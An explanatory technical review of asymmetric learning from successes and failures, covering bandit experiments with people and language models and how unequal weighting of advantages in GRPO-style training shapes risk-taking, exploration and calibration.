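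In another test, the agent chose between a sure reward and a gamble for twice as much. It faced the same gamble 50 times and had to learn the chance of winning. Compared with the constant-dopamine version, OpAL* accepted more of the gambles likely to win and fewer of those likely to lose. The improvement was larger for the gambles likely to lose.

The model's 50% threshold suits this test because the gamble becomes worthwhile at a 50% chance of winning. A gamble for five times the sure reward would be worth taking at 30%, but an agent that still lowered its dopamine whenever the chance was below 50% would become more cautious when it should accept. Jaskir and Frank also show that the model can reproduce the finding that people were more likely to accept the same gamble when it appeared among richer offers. That finding fits risk attitudes that change with the environment, but other mechanisms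 could produce it too.

### Where the advantage fails

The argument for biased values assumes that the amount of noise is fixed. Raising β from 5 to about 9.6 would reduce the noise enough for an agent with equal learning rates to pick the 20% option over the 10% option as often as the optimistic agent does, without misjudging either. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased agent with less noise could do equally well. People may be unable to choose more precisely, especially under time pressure, but a programmer can often change β.

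The argument also requires options with similar spreads, so that the bias moves their values in the same direction. Suppose the optimistic agent with β = 5 chooses between a sure 0.3 and a 20% chance of 1. It values the sure reward correctly but the gamble at 0.50, so it gambles 73% of the time and earns about 22.7 in 100 choices. The agent with equal rates gambles 38% of the time and earns about 26.2. The bias therefore loses about 3.5 per 100 choices here, although it gained one prize per 100 choices between two low-probability gambles. Pessimism can also reduce reward when rewards are plentiful, because a pessimist with the opposite ratio values an 80% chance of 1 at 0.50 and prefers a sure 0.7.

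Changing conditions can also turn a useful bias into a harmful one. If an agent values an option at 0.9 and the option stops giving rewards, the agent needs two losses to lower that value below 0.5 with α− = 0.3, but six with α− = 0.1. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, agents with a low α− tended to earn more when the odds were stable, but those with a higher α− earned more when the odds changed. Homma and Takezawa's tasks never changed, which may be one reason such low values of α− evolved.

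However, in Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations, moderate confirmation bias still helped agents that sometimes picked the option they valued less, even when the odds swapped or drifted. When agents always picked the option they valued more, no biased pair of learning rates did significantly better than equal rates, and a threefold bias, about the size some experiments have estimated in people, reduced earnings in changing environments.

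Rare errors with large penalties are the greatest danger for an optimistic learner. Suppose a gamble wins 1 on 99% of plays and loses 200 on the rest, for an average loss of 1.01. A learner with α+ four times α− settles on a value of about +0.49 and prefers the gamble to doing nothing. Most of the simulations that favour optimism used outcomes of 0 or 1, so a single mistake could forfeit at most one prize.

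A measured asymmetry is therefore not necessarily a defect. People with unequal learning rates may be compensating for noisy choices, and neural networks trained only to earn reward on slot-machine tasks can also appear to learn asymmetrically. Whether the asymmetry helps depends on how noisy the agent's choices are, which outcomes it sees, and whether its options differ in risk. An agent tuned on gambles with similar spreads may earn more on those gambles but choose badly when first offered a sure payment.

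## Do language models learn asymmetrically from outcomes in their prompts?

In text-based slot-machine games, several language models have appeared to learn much more from wins than from losses. But a tendency to stick with one option could produce the same choices, and models given a choice between a gamble and a sure payment did not behave like optimistic learners. Among newer models, some seem to learn asymmetrically, some seem to stick with one option, and a few of the latest showed no bias in the only test run on them.

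In these experiments, the prompt lists the outcomes so far, the model picks an option, and the experimenter adds the result to the list before asking again. The model's weights don't change, so it can adjust only to the information in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Researchers fit the two-rate rule to the model's choices, as they do with people, and the resulting learning rates only summarize those choices.

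### Claude in the casino

In the first study of this kind, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) gave an early model, Claude 1.3, a game that Lefebvre and colleagues had designed for people. The prompt described four casinos, each with two machines that paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the time. Claude visited each casino 24 times, for 96 choices in all, and saw only what its chosen machine paid.

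Over 50 runs, the fitted rates averaged 0.87 after good surprises and 0.10 after bad ones, compared with 0.36 and 0.22 for the people in the original experiment. In the conference version of the paper, Schubert and colleagues name the model as Claude 1.2 and give nearly the same rates, 0.86 and 0.08. They also found asymmetry in seven other models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and four versions of Llama 2.

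In a second game, the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid. Claude appeared to learn more from wins on the machine it had chosen but more from losses on the one it had declined, as in confirmation bias. In a third game, someone else made half of the choices, and Claude saw only the results of those. The fitted learning rates were 0.35 and 0.08 for Claude's own choices, but a single rate best described its learning from the other player's. People had shown both patterns in similar experiments.

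### Taking the fitted rates literally

Learning rates of 0.87 and 0.10 give an asymmetry level of 0.90. In the long run, a learner with those rates would value gambles as if the odds of winning were 8.7 times what they are. It would value a 10% chance of a dollar at 49 cents and a fair coin flip for a dollar at about 90 cents, so it would turn down a sure 80 cents for the coin flip.

The casino games can't show whether Claude would do this, because none of them included a sure payment. Schubert and colleagues also acknowledge that another process could have produced the fitted rates.

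Persistence is an obvious alternative explanation. Suppose a learner with these rates starts by valuing a machine at 25 cents. One win raises the estimate to about 47 cents, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 25. A player who stays with a machine that has won would make similar choices without overvaluing anything.

The same habit could explain the other two results. A player who sticks with one machine seems to ignore wins on the other, so fitting a learning model without a term for habit will produce a low learning rate for those wins. When someone else plays, the player has no choice of its own to repeat. Schubert and colleagues noted that experiments on people had not yet supported a rival explanation, but a year later Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed how easily perseverance can mimic confirmation bias in this kind of analysis.

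### Networks trained only to win

To find out why a language model might learn this way, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, from scratch on the same kinds of games, using no text. For each training game, they drew every machine's chance of winning at random, with all chances equally likely, and they trained the networks only to earn reward. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on the three games.

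The networks earned more than both Claude and people, and their choices showed all three patterns. Earlier research suggests that networks trained this way come close to the best possible strategy, so Schubert and colleagues concluded that asymmetric learning is rational in these games.

The result may also be a reason to distrust the fitted rates. An ideal learner that knows nothing about a machine would start by estimating a 50% chance of winning. One win would raise the estimate to 67% and one loss would lower it to 33%, so it treats the two alike. Its learning rate also falls with experience, from a third for the first outcome to a thirteenth for the eleventh, so two constant rates can't describe it accurately. If the networks were close to ideal and the fit still found strong asymmetry, the fitted rates may be a poor measure of how much the networks valued each machine.

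The training method may also have favoured persistence. It discounted rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, so a reward five steps away counted for only about a third of its value. That gave the networks less reason to try another machine just to learn about it. The strategy may therefore have been good for impatient players in particular.

### Gambles against sure payments

A better test is to let a model learn about a gamble when it can also take a sure amount. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) did this with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each agent made 100 choices between a sure 0 and a gamble with unknown odds. It saw the outcomes of both options after each choice, which rules out the hot stove effect. The study used 40 agents for each model and each way of presenting the history.

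The table compares their choices with the predictions of a learner with Claude's fitted rates and of a simple rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round.

| Gamble | True average | Value at rates of 0.87 and 0.10 | How often the last-round rule gambles | How often the models gambled | How often people gambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 (90%) or lose 10 (10%) | −0.1 | +0.9 | 90% | 74–90% | 71% |
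| Win 10 (10%) or lose 1 (90%) | +0.1 | +4.4 | 10% | 14–49% | 28% |

An optimistic learner should take both gambles and favor the second much more strongly. The models mostly took the first and avoided the second, as if the rare outcome hardly mattered. Confirmation bias could keep a learner that started with the sure 0 away from the second gamble, but it would also make switching rare, and these models switched constantly. After a loss of 10, they avoided the gamble for one round and then mostly went back to it.

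Averaged over four tasks, the last-round rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's. But when GPT-4o mini received the history as a conversation, it took the second gamble 49% of the time, and a rule of staying after a gain and switching otherwise fitted its choices much better. Neither rule requires unequal learning rates. These models didn't include Claude 1.3, so the results don't show how it would have chosen.

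Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found another reason models might neglect rare outcomes. They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral through five slot-machine tasks, for 1,200 runs in total. The models first learned about machines in fixed pairs, then chose between machines from different pairs.

One task paired a machine that paid about $18 with one that paid $15, and a machine that paid about $21 with one that paid $24. A learner that remembers the amounts will prefer the $21 machine to the $18 one, while a learner that remembers only which machine did better in its pair will prefer the $18 one. In the test phase, the models picked the machine with the better record in its pair 72% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a player who maximises reward. The models' rate rose to 93% when the prompt stated the comparison after each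 round.

A learner like this responds to how often an option wins but gives too little weight to the size of the win. Another task included a choice between a sure $28 and a machine that paid $27 four times out of five and otherwise $42. The sure $28 usually pays more, but the machine pays $30 on average. Here the models tended to favour options that usually did better, even when they paid less on average.

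Hayes and colleagues also fitted separate learning rates for outcomes that confirmed a choice and outcomes that contradicted it. With the plain prompt, these averaged 0.48 and 0.17 respectively. If the rates are taken literally and rewards are counted at face value, the gamble would be worth about $33. But the researchers note that unequal rates make the fitted learner repeat its earlier choices, which alone could reproduce part of the preference for machines that had done well in their pairs, so the two biases are hard to separate.

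The bias towards relative value also depends on the prompt. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that asking GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

### Stronger reactions to penalties

In some tasks, language models seem to give more weight to bad outcomes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people. In one task, players drew cards from four decks, two of which offered larger immediate rewards but did worse in the long run because of their penalties. All five language models scored higher than people. In the learning model fitted to the players' choices, four of the five also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did, while GPT-4o did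 not differ significantly from people.

The fitted model had only one learning rate and weighted penalties more heavily before any learning took place, so this is not the reverse of Claude's asymmetry.

A model's reaction to penalties also did not predict how much risk it took elsewhere. In a second task, the players saw the odds and bet on which colour of box hid a coin. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of what they could, even when the odds were only 6 to 4, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%. Yet all three had reacted more strongly to penalties than people did in the card game. Li and colleagues describe the heavy bettors as risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral player would also bet as much as possible if a correct guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, because each dollar bet at 6 to 4 would then gain 20 cents on average.

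### Rigid choices in newer models

Later experiments found models that hardly respond to losses. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on games with two options, using 200 runs of 100 choices for each condition. In one game, both options won 25% of the time, but with the least random output settings, the models chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They nearly always started with the option labelled X, and after a loss they switched only 3% to 9% of the time.

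Wang and colleagues fitted a rule with one learning rate, so their results can't show whether the models learned asymmetrically. The fitted rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and the parameter for consistency of choice was almost always at the highest value the researchers allowed. They interpret this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice, but suggest adding perseverance to the rule in future work to check whether it missed something.

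In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, the same researchers (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) then tested three newer models with two learning rates. They used a game in which each choice won or lost 100 coins and the better option kept changing. One option won 80% of the time and the other 20%, then both won 50%, and then the first two odds swapped. The models made 250 choices per run and saw only the outcomes of the options they chose.

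The researchers fitted the ordinary two-rate learning rule and a second rule that also lowered the value of the option the model had not chosen after a win and raised it after a loss. The table gives the results for the version in which the odds changed in a fixed order, along with results from people in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Switched after a loss | α+ and α−, first rule | τ, first rule | α+ and α−, second rule | τ, second rule |
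|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 0.42, 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.47, 0.02 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.26, 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.37, 0.14 | 0.73 |
| People | 50% | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.66 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 looks asymmetric and rigid under both rules. GPT-5.2 looks moderately asymmetric. Gemini 3 Flash looks neutral under the first rule and clearly optimistic under the second, even though the choices are the same. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the rates as literal properties of the models. They acknowledge that a tendency to repeat actions, which neither rule includes, could explain some of the consistency.

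If an option wins 80% of the time, one loss is weak evidence that its odds have changed, so staying with it can be reasonable. After the odds reversed, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took between three and seven choices to find the better option, while people typically took one. Both models still won about half of their choices or more. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84 wins in 250 choices, fewer than the 125 expected from choosing at random.

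These models all kept choosing an option after losses, whereas those tested by Horowitz and Plonsky usually abandoned the gamble after a loss. The difference may come from the models or from the prompts, since Horowitz and Plonsky always showed what the other option would have paid. Either way, a rate fitted in one game is a poor predictor of how a model will respond in another.

### Lessons from bad luck

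Some agents built on language models write themselves notes after each task and read them before the next, which gives a single outcome another way to influence later choices. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether luck in one decision affects the next through such notes, using 11 models newer than those in the other experiments.

Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools with long track records. In one task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. The model read an account of an earlier run in which an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed by chance. It then wrote a lesson, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. In a new session, the same model saw the full records, the result of the earlier run and the lesson, and chose a tool.

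One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it should barely affect which tool the models choose. But after reading a lesson written from such a failure, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they did so 0.4% of the time, even though they still saw that the last run had failed. Lessons written after a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

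The models therefore seem to have learned more from bad luck than from good luck, the opposite of what Claude 1.3 appeared to do. But a learner with equal learning rates for both could show the same difference. In the example, a failure makes the better tool look worse than the other if the learning rate is above 0.28, while a lucky success makes the worse tool look better only if the rate is above 0.60. A learner with both rates at 0.4 would switch after the failure but not after the success.

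The average also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Increase in choices of the worse tool caused by the lesson (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 | 13 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35 |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no asymmetry here. They never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they had read a lesson or the irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one of its lessons that "One failure is expected variance". The three models could still be rigid, because the better tool never changed and they had no reason to switch.

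Some of the switching by other models may have been sensible caution. The lessons increased choices of the worse tool by 18 percentage points in the half of the tasks where a failure might have meant that the tool was broken, but by only 4 points in the half that stated that failures were independent events.

The instructions for writing lessons probably contributed too. After a failure, ReasoningBank has the model work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it next time, which implies that something was wrong with the decision. When Nakayashiki also asked the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, choices of the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and letting the model recommend no change, reduced them to 3.1%. Either change might also stop an agent from noticing that a tool has really broken, which the experiment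 couldn't test because every failure in it was meaningless.

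## Does weighting successes and failures unequally in training change a model's taste for risk?

Unequal weighting can change a model's taste for risk if the training includes real gambles. A model that learns more from above-average results than from below-average ones gradually comes to prefer a coin flip to a sure payment with the same average value. But much of the reinforcement learning for language models uses questions with right or wrong answers, where unequal weights mainly affect how varied the model's answers are and how stable its training is. No published study appears to have varied these weights and then offered the model gambles.

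### How the training works

The value learners in earlier sections estimated what each option was worth. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods instead, which directly change how likely the model is to give each response. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example 16.
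2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is the answer's advantage. The original version also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become likelier and answers with negative advantages become less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

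When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

If 2 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.125. Without the division, each right answer has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125. An advantage is like a prediction error, with the group's average as the expectation. A developer can make the learning asymmetric by multiplying positive advantages by one weight, w+, and negative advantages by another, w−.

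### A sure payment or a coin flip

Suppose a model chooses between a sure 0.5 and a fair coin flip for 0 or 1. Its average reward is 0.5 however often it flips, so in a large group the sure payment has an advantage of about 0. A winning flip has an advantage of +0.5 and a losing flip −0.5. If p is the model's current probability of flipping, the average change in its log odds of flipping is proportional to

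p(1 − p)(w+ − w−)/4

With equal weights, training favors neither option. If w+ is larger, the model chooses the flip more and more often, and if w− is larger, it learns to take the sure payment. Unequal weights therefore make the model either risk-seeking or risk-averse, even though the two options are worth the same on average.

The effect is strong enough to lower the model's average reward. With w+ three times w−, it learns to flip rather than take any sure amount below about 0.67. It takes sure amounts above 0.75, which is where a value learner with the same ratio would be indifferent. Between these amounts it settles on a mixture, such as flipping half the time when the sure amount is 0.7. The average reward is then 0.6, and both options have a weighted advantage of 0.3. For the sure amount, this is 3 × 0.1. For the flip, it is the average of 3 × 0.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss.

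When w− is five times w+, the model learns to take any sure amount above 0.3 and to choose the coin flip over any sure amount below about 0.17. Between those amounts, it keeps whichever choice it strongly favoured at the start of training.

### Chance in the world and chance in sampling

With the coin, the same choice can score 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, but a given answer to a mathematics problem gets the same mark every time. A group's marks therefore differ only because the model wrote different answers. As Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, the next state in text generation is just the existing text plus the token, or piece of a word, that the model has chosen. Chance enters only through the model's own sampling, so the model can't overvalue a right answer because its mark happened to be lucky.

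Right-or-wrong marks also leave little room for a risk attitude. If every result is 0 or 1, the option with the better chance of a 1 also has the higher average, and there is no sure payment in between. Unequal weights then can't make the model favour the worse option. They do change how much it learns from each question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability s, the average update from a fresh group of answers is the ordinary update multiplied by

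(1 − s)w+ + s × w−

A larger w+ therefore gives more weight to hard questions, and a larger w− gives more weight to easy ones. With w+ = 1 and w− = 5, the multiplier is 1.5 for a question the model gets right 2 times in 16, and 4.5 for one it gets right 14 times in 16.

Single updates differ from this average in ways that affect how varied the model's answers are. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the model writes only one of them. A positive update makes that solution more likely, so the model writes it more often and it is reinforced again, while the other becomes less likely. A negative update takes probability away from a wrong answer and spreads it over the alternatives, including correct solutions that the model has not yet tried.

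The two kinds of chance are not always distinct. Suppose a grader gives 0.5 for a cautious partial answer and 1 for a complete proof, and the model completes half of the proofs it attempts. Attempting a proof is then a gamble on the model's own later sampling, and a larger w+ could encourage it. Unlike the odds of a coin flip, the odds of this gamble can improve, because training also makes the successful proofs more likely. Models that trade in markets or deal with customers also face chance in the world.

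### Training on successes or failures

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three language models only on their right answers, only on their wrong answers, or on both. Training only on right answers shortened responses and quickly reduced entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training only on wrong answers kept entropy higher and made responses longer.

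Training on right answers alone or wrong answers alone did not work well. Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess instead of reasoning step by step when it learned only from right answers, and it eventually produced garbled text when it learned only from wrong ones. An earlier study had found that training on wrong answers alone made models more likely to solve a problem within several attempts. Tang and colleagues found that it did no better than ordinary training on this measure, and matched it for just one of their models.

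They then multiplied the advantages of right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while training Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Larger weights on right answers raised the training reward faster but reduced variety, and larger weights on wrong answers did the opposite. The ratio of the two weights seemed to matter more than the size of either. The best results on separate validation problems came from giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones.

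In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the best weights were even more unequal for open-ended medical questions, where answers are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. They counted an answer as positive if it scored at least the group's average, and varied w+ and w− separately between 0.05 and 5. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B on one set of test questions. The first measure is overlap in wording with a reference answer, and the second is similarity in meaning.

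| w+ | w− | Overlap in wording | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.922 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.903 |

Both of the best settings weight negative answers five times as heavily as positive ones. With w+ at 5, entropy fell almost to zero. With w− at 5, the reward was highest but fluctuated late in training. The ratio alone can't explain the scores, since the second and third rows share a ratio but score quite differently. Small differences may also be noise, because ordinary GRPO scored 0.301 for wording here but 0.312 in another comparison on the same questions. Zeng and colleagues concluded that no fixed ratio suits all of training, and their method lowers w+ as entropy falls and raises it as entropy grows.

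In the coin-flip example, a ratio of one to five would make a model give up the flip for a sure 0.35, but in these experiments, weighting failures more heavily made the models explore more. A developer who knew only the ratio could easily misjudge how the model would gamble.

The largest improvements came from Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO, which doesn't favour right or wrong answers overall. It gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right answers and to likely tokens in wrong ones, and reduces this extra weight as training goes on. The table compares its average score on five reasoning benchmarks with those of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and of W-REINFORCE, which weights whole wrong answers more heavily than right ones.

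| Model | DAPO | W-REINFORCE | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

### Risk-sensitive GRPO

Some training methods are risk-seeking by name. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, wanted to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing a model to the few solutions it already favours. Instead of the average reward, their algorithm, RS-GRPO, maximises

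(1/β) × log E[exp(βr)]

where r is the reward for an answer and E is the average over the model's answers. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward that any of the answers gets, and large negative values of β bring it close to the lowest. RS-GRPO uses a positive β and replaces the usual advantage with

(1/β) × (exp(βr) / average of exp(βr) in the group − 1)

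If rewards depended on luck, this would create a taste for gambles. At β = 2, a fair coin flip for a reward of 0 or 1 has a certainty equivalent of about 0.72. But Jiang and colleagues designed the method for exploration and illustrated it with a task that involves no luck.

In that task, a simulated agent chose among 100 actions with fixed rewards. At first it strongly favoured an action worth 0.6, although another was worth 1. It found the better action when β was 4 or more, but otherwise stayed with the one worth 0.6.

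A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent picks an action worth 0.6 with probability 90%, one worth 0 with probability 9%, and one worth 1 with probability 1%. Its average reward is 0.55, so the best action has an advantage of 0.45 and the 0.6 action has an advantage of 0.05. But the agent picks the 0.6 action 90 times as often, so that action gets ten times as much reinforcement in total, and the best action becomes less likely. With β = 8, the advantage of the 0.6 action is slightly negative and that of the best action is about 2.5, so the best action becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues proved that a large enough β always makes the best action more likely in such a step, but also that raising β further eventually slows the improvement.

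With right-or-wrong marks, the formula does something simpler. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* that it multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number:

(e^β − 1) / (β(1 − s + s × e^β))

where s is now the share of right answers in the group. The table shows the effect at β = 2, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Right answers out of 16 | Ordinary advantages (right, wrong) | Multiplier | Risk-sensitive advantages (right, wrong) |
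|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.875, −0.125 | 1.78 | +1.554, −0.222 |
| 8 | +0.500, −0.500 | 0.76 | +0.381, −0.381 |
| 14 | +0.125, −0.875 | 0.48 | +0.061, −0.424 |

For the question with 2 right answers, the algorithm learns about 1.8 times as much from successes and failures alike, so it does not favour gains over losses. It gives more weight to questions the model gets right less than about a third of the time, and less to easier ones.

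Jiang and colleagues tested RS-GRPO with β = 2 on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives averages for three of their models. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, then the percentage solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7, 30.5 | 21.4, 37.5 | 21.3, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9, 28.7 | 26.6, 45.3 | 28.6, 48.3 |
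| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8, 38.4 | 27.7, 48.1 | 30.3, 53.1 |

RS-GRPO mainly improves the chance of finding a correct answer at least once. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved 8% of the problems that GRPO never solved, at rates of up to 40%, while 3% changed in the opposite direction. It also sometimes failed on problems that GRPO always solved. Two competing methods solved more problems than RS-GRPO in 32 attempts with this model (49.8% and 51.0%), but fewer in one attempt. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, RS-GRPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had hundreds of attempts.

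Yu and colleagues extended the method to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. Their version uses a higher β when more of the text is still masked. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate from 3.9% with GRPO to 9.6%, and its success rate within 64 attempts by about 10 percentage points. They used the test results to choose the settings and the stage of training to report, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

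The benefit of emphasising hard questions depends on how good the model already is. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis tried several weightings that favour hard questions. One divides each advantage by the share of right answers, so if 2 of 16 answers are right, each right answer counts +7 and each wrong one −1. A 3-billion-parameter model that started at 2.5% on arithmetic puzzles reached about 80% with this method and 74% with GRPO. The weighting made no meaningful difference in two other experiments, where the models had already learned to reason from worked examples and started at 30% and 40%.

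### Training on the worst outcomes

Developers can also train a model to avoid rare bad results. Chaudhary and colleagues did this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Their method first trains the model on whole batches of responses, then gradually drops the responses with the highest rewards until the model learns only from the worst ones.

One experiment trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews in a positive tone, using either ordinary or risk-averse reinforcement learning. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The text became slightly less natural by a standard measure. In two tests with toxic openings, the risk-averse version also did better on the worst cases. GPT-J, a larger model, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on the film reviews,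 but in only one training run.

This method is risk-averse and RS-GRPO is risk-seeking, yet both can give extra weight to difficult prompts. RS-GRPO optimizes for the best of many answers to the same question. The risk-averse method pools responses to different prompts, and the worst responses tend to follow the most hostile prompts. A developer therefore can't infer from either label whether the finished model would accept a bet.

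Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made a model's caution adjustable after training. The model takes a risk level α as an extra input and learns to improve the worst share α of its responses to each prompt, such as the worst fifth at α = 0.2. They trained one model at five levels of α and tested it at four levels in between.

The table shows results at α = 0.2 for a model with 70 million parameters. The scores are averages over the worst fifth of responses, and higher is better.

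| Method | Safety task | Positive film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level stated in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Separate risk-averse model trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 0.29 |
| Separate risk-averse model trained at α = 0.2 | 8.58 | 0.68 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 0.67 |

The adjustable model nearly matches one trained for this risk level, with only about 1% more parameters. On the safety task, though, a model trained at the most cautious level, α = 0.1, did almost as well at every other level, so adjustability added little. It helped more with film reviews, where at α = 0.8 the most cautious model scored 0.79 and the adjustable one 0.90. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on automatic scores and acknowledge that people might judge the responses differently.

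These methods make bad responses rarer or less severe. This caution is useful, but it concerns randomness in the model's own sampling, so a model could learn never to insult anyone and still prefer a coin flip to a sure payment.

### When the outcome depends on luck

Weighting successes and failures equally doesn't guarantee neutral learning when outcomes are random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of random events, and rewarded each prediction with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Predicting the true probability earns the highest average reward, yet training with GRPO made the models extremely overconfident.

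The cause was the division by the standard deviation. Suppose an experiment succeeds 80% of the time, and half of a group's answers predict 80% while the other half predict 99%. The 99% prediction scores 0.21 higher after a success but 3.0 lower after a failure, so the accurate 80% prediction scores 0.43 higher on average. But dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap between two equally common scores into a gap of exactly 2. The overconfident prediction then scores 2 higher in 80% of cases and 2 lower in 20%, which puts it 1.2 ahead on average.

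In a simulation with 20 types of event, GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest value allowed, 1% or 99%. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 when the researchers left out the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, and the gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

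*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason. The paper proves that the division distorts which prediction is best to report unless the scores vary equally under every possible outcome.

This distortion shrinks a rare large penalty until it counts no more than a common small gain. GRPO could therefore teach a model to accept a bet that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot, at least if all the answers in a group face the same outcome. This is a conjecture, because Bereket and Leskovec measured predicted probabilities rather than bets.

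When models train on slot-machine games, the randomness in their environment is even closer to that of a choice between gambles. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on such games with reinforcement learning and by imitating expert play. Both methods improved the models' choices but also encouraged them to seek short-term reward. This means the models explored too little, which doesn't show whether they would prefer a gamble to a sure payment equal to its average payout.

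### The missing experiment

A search found no study that varies the training weights on successes and failures (w+ and w−) and then measures a language model's choices between gambles. The nearest match was *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what it calls loss aversion training on gambling-style tasks. Loss aversion usually means weighting gains and losses unequally in the reward, rather than learning from them unequally.

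Other researchers directly train models to have a particular risk attitude. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes models on choices between two options, using a fixed utility function to decide which choice is correct. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) makes risk aversion an explicit training goal. Such work can show that training changes risk attitudes, but not that weighting successes and failures unequally does so as a side effect.

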